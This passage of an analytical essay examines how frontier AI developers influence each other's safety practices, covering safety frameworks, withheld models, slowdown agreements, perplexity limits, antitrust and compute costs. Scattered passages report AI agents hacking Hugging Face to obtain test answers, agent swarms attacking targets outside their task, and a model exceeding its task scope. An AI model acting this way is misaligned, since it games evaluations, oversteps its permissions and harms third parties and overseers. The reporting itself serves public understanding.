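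OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both have the same basic design. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish their own frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have since called for frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

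Anthropic (2026) counts other developers' adoption of similar policies as a success for its own, but other organisations were involved throughout. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped Anthropic write the policy and urged other developers to adopt something similar. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI had announced a "preparedness" team by then. OpenAI would therefore probably have published some kind of framework within a year or so even without Anthropic's example, which is more likely to have influenced the framework's form and date.

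The link to legislation is easier to believe, because a company that has already written a safety framework cannot easily tell a legislature that writing one is impossible. Anthropic also lobbied for SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, and Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped to pass them.

Other developers mainly adopted the practice of publishing a safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they decide what goes in it. Anthropic had also hoped that companies and governments would agree that a risk had arrived when a model reached one of its capability thresholds, but by its own account this mostly didn't happen.

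### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from a more demanding list it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave three other reasons besides the argument that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. First, it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by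 the end. Second, politics in Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND judges that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Next Web quotes the remark in *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

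These are reasonable grounds for doubting that Anthropic could have kept the old promise at the higher levels, but they do less to justify having made it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The promise mattered most when rivals were pressing ahead, which is the situation Anthropic now gives as its reason for withdrawing it.

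An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes some promises about delay. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
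- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay.

The last of these is a written promise to imitate, and it shows the likely limits of imitation. Anthropic will copy a safeguard that is no more burdensome for it than it was for the rival, but it doesn't promise to wait until the safeguard is in place. The first promise may never apply, since leads among frontier developers now last only weeks. Anthropic made clear in April that it remains free to pause whenever it likes.

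Anthropic may also have imitated OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other developers will now use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some close observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

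### Withholding a model

A developer can also set an example by holding back a model it has already built. This is a greater sacrifice than publishing a policy, so rivals and governments have more reason to take it seriously. There are three prominent cases.

| | GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer held back | The full model, for almost nine months | General release; about 50 partners had access at first | Parts of training and testing, for weeks |
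| Time until a rival matched it | About six months | About four weeks | Twelve weeks at most, on general ability |
| How governments responded | Hardly at all | The White House planned to vet new models; three more developers agreed to government testing | Anger in Congress, mostly about rogue agents |

GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. The delay did little to keep such models from the public. By November, two graduate students from Brown University had published their own copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing, and the software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger model in full in September. Other developers did not adopt the delay as a general rule. The danger also turned out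 to be small, and when OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Mythos was a more serious case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, limited them to using it for cybersecurity, and later extended the programme to about 150 more. Restricting the release was Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint up to then. Its rivals had copied its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a footnote in the system card says that the policy did not require the restriction.

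By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The match was close, but a later version of Mythos did better in one of the simulated attacks on a company network described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced anything. AISI had also estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, several developers were bound to reach this level at around the same time. Anthropic's decision gave defenders perhaps a month's head start and had no obvious effect on OpenAI's timetable.

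The effect on the White House may have been larger. President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI safety order on his first day in office. Fifteen months later, Axios reported that his staff were considering a formal government review of new models before release. The Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and an executive order on AI followed in June. The administration was not trying to please Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted two months before.

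Officials, however, were reacting to what Mythos could do as well as to Anthropic's refusal to sell it. If Anthropic had released the model in the ordinary way, its hacking skills would still have caused alarm, and GPT-5.5 would have provided the same evidence a month later. Withholding Mythos probably brought the government's response forward by some weeks and may have allowed it to begin before a serious attack, but this effect was small compared with that of the capability itself.

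OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because it "cannot rule out" that the model has critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model has critical cyber capabilities if it can break into well-defended critical systems without human help. Shortly before the slowdown, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. According to a Chinese news report, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its newest model for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August (凤凰网, *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变*, 2026). Altman said the industry would eventually need shared safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until then.

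Two weeks after that report, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces this pause to two of Anthropic's own incidents, which the company had reported in late July. Both companies had discovered at about the same time that their agents were breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its pause, but there is little reason to think that it caused the pause.

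The slowdown did not keep OpenAI out of the race for long, either. It released GPT-6 Astra within weeks. In September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that OpenAI withheld the model because it had not kept within the scope of its tasks. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2.

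Anthropic is now testing whether a delay can spread without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November it pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no incident triggered the decision. The company will also try a 14-day wait before using a frontier model to help train the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require something like 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the delay as an attempt to nudge other companies into calling for a larger halt. If another developer postpones a model by January without an incident of its own, that would be better evidence of influence than any of the three older cases.

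### Shared research

Rivals adopt safety research most readily when it also saves them money. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in December 2022, is a well-documented example. A developer writes a list of principles. The model drafts an answer to a troublesome request, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developer uses those choices for further training instead of paying people for thousands of hours of work judging answers.

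The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a version of Anthropic's constitutional AI method to train its V3 model. V3 voted on the quality of its own answers to questions with no checkable solution, and DeepSeek trained it on the results. DeepSeek named the method and cited Anthropic's paper in its technical report of December 2024. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because DeepSeek, a rival, credited Anthropic with the idea.

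It is less clear that DeepSeek's use of Anthropic's method made anything safer. Anthropic designed the method to make models harmless with little human labelling, whereas DeepSeek reported that it improved V3's scores on subjective tests of quality. A developer using the method can also write whatever principles it likes. The case fits the model of shared safety research in which rivals give up part of a safety gain for better performance. Someone else would probably have thought of using AI feedback soon anyway, since human labels are expensive for everyone.

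There is less evidence of spread for classifiers, a technique that bears more directly on catastrophe. Anthropic built these separate AI systems to meet its ASL-3 standard. They screen requests and answers for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says that some other companies have since added similar classifiers, but doesn't name them. OpenAI described a monitor for biological threats in April 2025, a few months after Anthropic published its research on classifiers but a month before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, or both companies may have seen their models improve at biology and chosen the same tool.

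### Political money

Developers and their investors also try to change the rules their rivals must follow. In the United States, much of the money they spend on this goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest opponent of AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, which together is only about half of what it announced. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the previous quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from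 OpenAI's staff. (Their own newsletter's reporting was said to have contributed to that backlash.)

On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 53. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Some of the money for safety came from employees of Anthropic and of OpenAI, whose president funded the opposing side.

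Companies copied one another's political spending, in that each side spent in response to the other. But it is hard to find a policy that this spending changed. The committee Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, in a New York congressional primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The committee even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

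Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters overwhelmingly want regulation and that no amount of PAC money can overcome this. The November elections fit that conclusion. Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI and data centres, and the Democratic leader in the House had already promised to make AI regulation a priority for a new majority. The summer's rogue agents probably did more than Anthropic's donations to create this pressure for regulation, and would have done so without them. Money may matter more while bills are being drafted, when few voters are watching. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposal to let government block models that fail independent tests.

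### Evaluators with an employee's access

The best evidence that one developer changed another's conduct comes from September 2026. In an essay calling for slower development, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give external evaluators the same access as its employees so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Within a day, Altman wrote that he agreed "with Dario" about pacing and that OpenAI would also give external evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

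Both companies were under the same pressure that week. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned with a warning of disaster, and senators were angry about the attack on Hugging Face. This pressure explains why OpenAI wanted to announce something, but not why it chose this practice. The practice was specific, no other developer had proposed it so prominently, and Altman's reply referred to the person who had. By contrast, other developers copied the original safety framework months later, and METR and the British government were pushing the same idea.

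The frameworks have so far had larger consequences than the promise about evaluators, because several governments have written them into law, but the promise is easier to trace to one company. By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. OpenAI's announcement shows that a rival will quickly match a promise of openness when refusing would look bad, though it is not yet clear how much OpenAI's evaluators will be able to see. Altman did not offer to delay a model in return for Anthropic doing the same, which would have required an agreement between the two companies.

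## Agreements among developers to slow down

Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI by delaying its model six weeks. If both companies had postponed their next models by six weeks, neither would have lost ground to the other. If every other developer near the frontier had done the same, the next advance would have come the full six weeks late, however short Anthropic's lead was.

An agreement to slow down can delay the frontier by no more than the members' lead over the best developer outside it. Suppose the members are nine months ahead and slow to half speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after eighteen months, when the frontier is nine months behind schedule. After that the outsider leads, and the members can't delay the frontier any further. If the members had stopped altogether, the outsider would have caught up after nine months, and the delay would have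 been the same. But slowing to half speed keeps the members ahead for twice as long and gives them new models to study throughout.

### What an agreement needs

A member may still do better by breaking the agreement. Suppose a month is worth 3 points to each of two developers if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 to a developer that slows down alone. If racing against a slowed rival is worth 4, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the developers' position in July. If racing against a slowed rival is worth only 2, perhaps because the racer fears an accident with its own model, each will slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

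Reliable inspection is enough to sustain an agreement between two developers that would each slow down if the other did. If each would rather pull ahead while the other slows down, the agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. This statement is weak evidence of what the company would do if it had the chance to gain a tempting lead.

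The collapse of the agreement can be the penalty for cheating. With the first set of payoffs, a company that cheats gains 1 point a month until the other side notices, then loses 2 points for each month the agreement would have continued. If discovery takes six months, cheating is worthwhile only if the agreement had less than three months left at that point. This is reassuring if the companies expect to compete for years, but much less so if six months of secret progress would let one of them automate its research and gain a permanent lead, because the other would resume the race too late to catch up.

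An agreement to slow down needs four things. It must include every developer close enough to take the lead. It must set a limit that members can measure, or they will disagree about what counts as cheating. Members must be able to detect a breach before it gives the violator a decisive lead. They also need a way to persuade outsiders to join or to get governments to restrain them.

### The attempt in autumn 2026

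Support for slowing down was widespread inside the companies before their chief executives took it up. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

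On 6 September, Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Pachocki asked for coordinated limits on scaling when safety cannot keep up. He also wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He had worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he accused both of concentrating on beating each other. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement,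 in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his forecasts as advertising for Anthropic, though they may still be wrong.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

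Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each developer gives external evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they can verify promises about pace. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

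He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet deceive or hack to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

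An American agreement alone would probably not delay the frontier by the hoped-for year or two. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that in November Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep their speed, an American halt can delay the frontier by at most nine months. If they slow by a fifth because they have no new American models to learn from, a two-year halt would delay it by 13.8 months. A delay of a year or two therefore depends on the third step, or on something else that slows Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nonetheless suggests that beginning with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier scenario put international coordination first.

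Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded "Dario is right," and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing development. Parekh adds that Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, that Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia dissented, and that Washington then called the whole thing a hoax. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

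Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis lead four of the five developers with the most compute, so the attempt came close to having enough American members. But they had endorsed a principle without setting a common limit. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. The White House accord later that month gave the idea some official support but did not make it binding.

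### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers could share. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N to the N tokens that really came next, then:

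*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N*

*perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)*

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

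According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences in the score evidently accompany large differences in ability, so any agreed limit on it would have to be precise.

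On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers use a measure like this to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before raising each limit. If the first limit were 0.72, for example, no member would train a model past it until all the members, or an outside body, accepted that the safeguards were good enough. The members would then set the next limit.

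Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It improves fairly predictably as developers use more compute and data, so a developer can forecast when a planned model will reach a limit. Developers can also measure it during pretraining, before they turn the model into an agent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it as one good measure among the several he thinks the field needs. He also thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

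Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is strong, and Pachocki's own post supports it. He acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity, yet this reasoning makes models much better at hard problems. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in ability.

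Developers could also cheat by making a model look worse than it is, rather than better as on ordinary tests. For instance, a developer could train a model less on the kind of text in the test and more on computer code, so that its prediction error on the test stayed above the limit while its most valuable skills improved. Even honest developers would need to agree on the test text and the unit of measurement, because a model that splits text into longer tokens has more to predict at each step.

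Kaplan's third objection follows from the first. If an agreement limits how well a model predicts text but not how much reinforcement learning it gets afterwards, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning. The agreement would then encourage the kind of training that OpenAI suspended on its newest model in August, when it slowed work on Astra.

These criticisms are weaker if perplexity is one of several limits rather than the only one. Developers could also limit the compute used for all stages of training, which is harder to disguise because large clusters of chips are easy to find and count, although better methods get more out of the same chips. Another option is a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days, during which its safety and security teams may use the new model. Two weeks is easy to measure, but an evaluator would have to judge which research is for safety, and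 safety research overlaps with other research.

### What the companies did between September and December

The table lists the main statements and acts of restraint alongside the releases. The release dates come from the developers' announcements, Artificial Analysis and press reports.

| Month | Statements and restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| September | Essays by Pachocki and Amodei; endorsements; OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 | GPT-6 Astra, days before Pachocki's essay |
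| October | No new joint step by the four leaders | Meta's Muse Wonder; Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| November | OpenAI publishes perplexity figures and proposes limits; Anthropic delays its next model | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra; Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| Early December | Anthropic publishes its perplexity figures | |

The endorsements did not stop the companies from competing for customers. Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis described the company's pace of release as accelerating. Spending has not visibly fallen either. By late October, the five largest American cloud and internet companies had made more than $3 trillion in future commitments, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

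The November releases, the spending commitments and Pachocki's figures don't show that the attempt to slow down has failed. Training a frontier model takes months, so the developers must have done much of the work on November's models before Amodei wrote his essay. He also never asked anyone to stop releasing models, so a new release doesn't contradict him. The spending commitments include leases of up to 30 years, and the data centres will serve customers as well as train models. Pachocki's figures show a steep acceleration during 2026, but most of that year had passed by September. Outsiders also can't see the strongest models inside the companies, which could be well ahead of or well behind where they would have been without the attempt.

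Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it changes when training starts. Pretraining of its next frontier model will begin in January at the earliest, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models now on sale are unaffected. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety, alignment and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its defences against misuse improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which it is in a race whose leaders are weeks apart.

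But Anthropic announced these measures three weeks after releasing the top-ranked model, when it had the least to lose by holding back. Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments. They are unilateral and do not depend on what OpenAI or Google does, and Anthropic's short lead limits how far it can hold back. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is even weaker evidence of an agreement, because that model had a specific fault.

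A better test will be possible in 2027. Pachocki suggested in November that another rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as early as that year. If several developers keep publishing their models' perplexity, and it falls much more slowly than they forecast while their compute keeps growing, a deliberate slowdown will be a plausible explanation, though their training methods may also have stopped improving so fast.

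### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, especially those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like a limit on output, though a court might weigh its effects because this kind of agreement is new.

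Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Justice Department has also challenged an alleged agreement to slow technology. It accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case in 1969. AI developers say they want to delay a more dangerous product rather than a safer one, but the legal form of the agreement is similar.

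The risk depends on what the developers do, roughly as follows. The ratings are judgements, and no court has ruled on any of these actions for frontier AI.

| Conduct | Risk under US antitrust law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Developers jointly ask Congress for a law | Low | The law largely protects joint lobbying |
| They share safety research or test methods | Fairly low | It rarely limits competition |
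| They exchange training schedules | Higher | It helps rivals coordinate |
| They promise one another to delay or cap models | High | It resembles a limit on output |
| They deny chips or cloud services to outsiders | High | It resembles a boycott |

The law is therefore most restrictive about what an agreement needs in order to work. Members need to know one another's progress to detect cheating, and they need some leverage over outsiders. An external evaluator could reduce the legal risk of sharing progress by checking members' schedules without passing them to rivals.

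*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action filed six days after Amodei's essay, in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination. They rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and the plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They treat Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

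Developers can publicly agree that AI should slow down without promising to slow it. The defendants' continued releases may also help them in court, as evidence that the slowdown had little effect. The suit could still discourage cooperation long before any judgment. A Lawfare contributor argues that even perceived legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on safety, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection.

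No government appears to have exempted or ordered such an agreement yet. When the plaintiffs filed their case, they pointed out that Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had ordered the conduct. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are already lawful, which is less than an exemption. Guidance would help developers share tests and research, but it probably couldn't make a joint cap on models legally safe.

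Legislation would avoid the difficulty, because developers that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. This may partly explain why Amodei changed his approach. In September he wanted developers to coordinate with government support. By 30 November he was outlining a law for companies at or near the frontier, with thresholds that would block training or deployment unless safety had improved along with capability.

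### Whether a pact would protect incumbents

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects that his company is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and should not set the pace. Companies that agree to slow down can sell each model for longer and spend less on replacing it, while customers wait for something better. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

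A limit at the frontier does not protect leaders from the companies behind them. If the leaders may not go below a log-perplexity of 0.76, a developer at 0.85 can close the gap while they wait. Several companies would then be selling models of similar quality, and prices would probably fall. Leaders who wanted only to keep rivals out would do better to lobby for expensive licences for all developers, including small ones.

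The objection is stronger against an agreement in which members decide when to raise the limit. They could wait until each had its next model ready and call the delay a safety review. They could also require safeguards too expensive for any newcomer to meet. Critics and supporters of pacing can agree that the companies bound by the limit should not control it. Amodei's proposed law would give government or licensed third parties the power to test models and block them, which answers part of Karpf's complaint. The proposal does not specify who would pay the third parties, and a tester that depends on a few large developers for income has a reason to go easy on them.

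## What it costs to stay at the frontier, and what investors want in return

Very few organisations could afford to join the frontier developers, even if no rule kept them out. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. It spent $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

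### Where the money goes

Anthropic's October filing to go public disclosed its finances in detail for the first time. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and had an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so its operating costs were about $34.5 billion. Computing accounted for 55% of those costs.

Anthropic has so far rented most of its computing, so a single bill covers chips, data centres and power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Power costs much less. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 2 gigawatts of computing at the start of the year. Running that much equipment non-stop for a year would use $1.2 billion of electricity at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, or about 7% of what Anthropic was then paying for computing. The supply of power is a bigger constraint than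 its price. 22V Research expects Anthropic to reach more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to Great Britain's average electricity demand.

Serving customers is also cheap relative to what they pay. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on running Claude for customers. Customers paid $16.3 billion in the same period, so the computing needed to serve them cost at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it would be extremely profitable until customers left for better ones.

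Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Its third-quarter costs, including salaries, sales and offices, were about $4.5 billion before computing, stock-based pay and non-cash donations. Stock-based pay added roughly $1 billion. Even if the combined total of roughly $5.5 billion had all gone to staff, it would have been little more than half the cost of computing.

### Where the money comes from

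OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

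Customers now supply comparable amounts. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). Sacra estimates that Anthropic's had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

These figures seem to conflict with Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. The charge involved no cash payment, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over those six months.

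The developers' spending commitments are the more serious burden. In September Parekh put OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. By November, when Anthropic amended its filing, it had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, half of which fall due before 2031.

The large technology companies spend on the same scale every year. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, although some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

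### A new entrant's budget

The table shows the estimated cost of matching Anthropic's research for one year, assuming a new developer starts with a model as good as Anthropic's, pays the same prices for computing and has no customers to serve. The staff and other costs are guesses.

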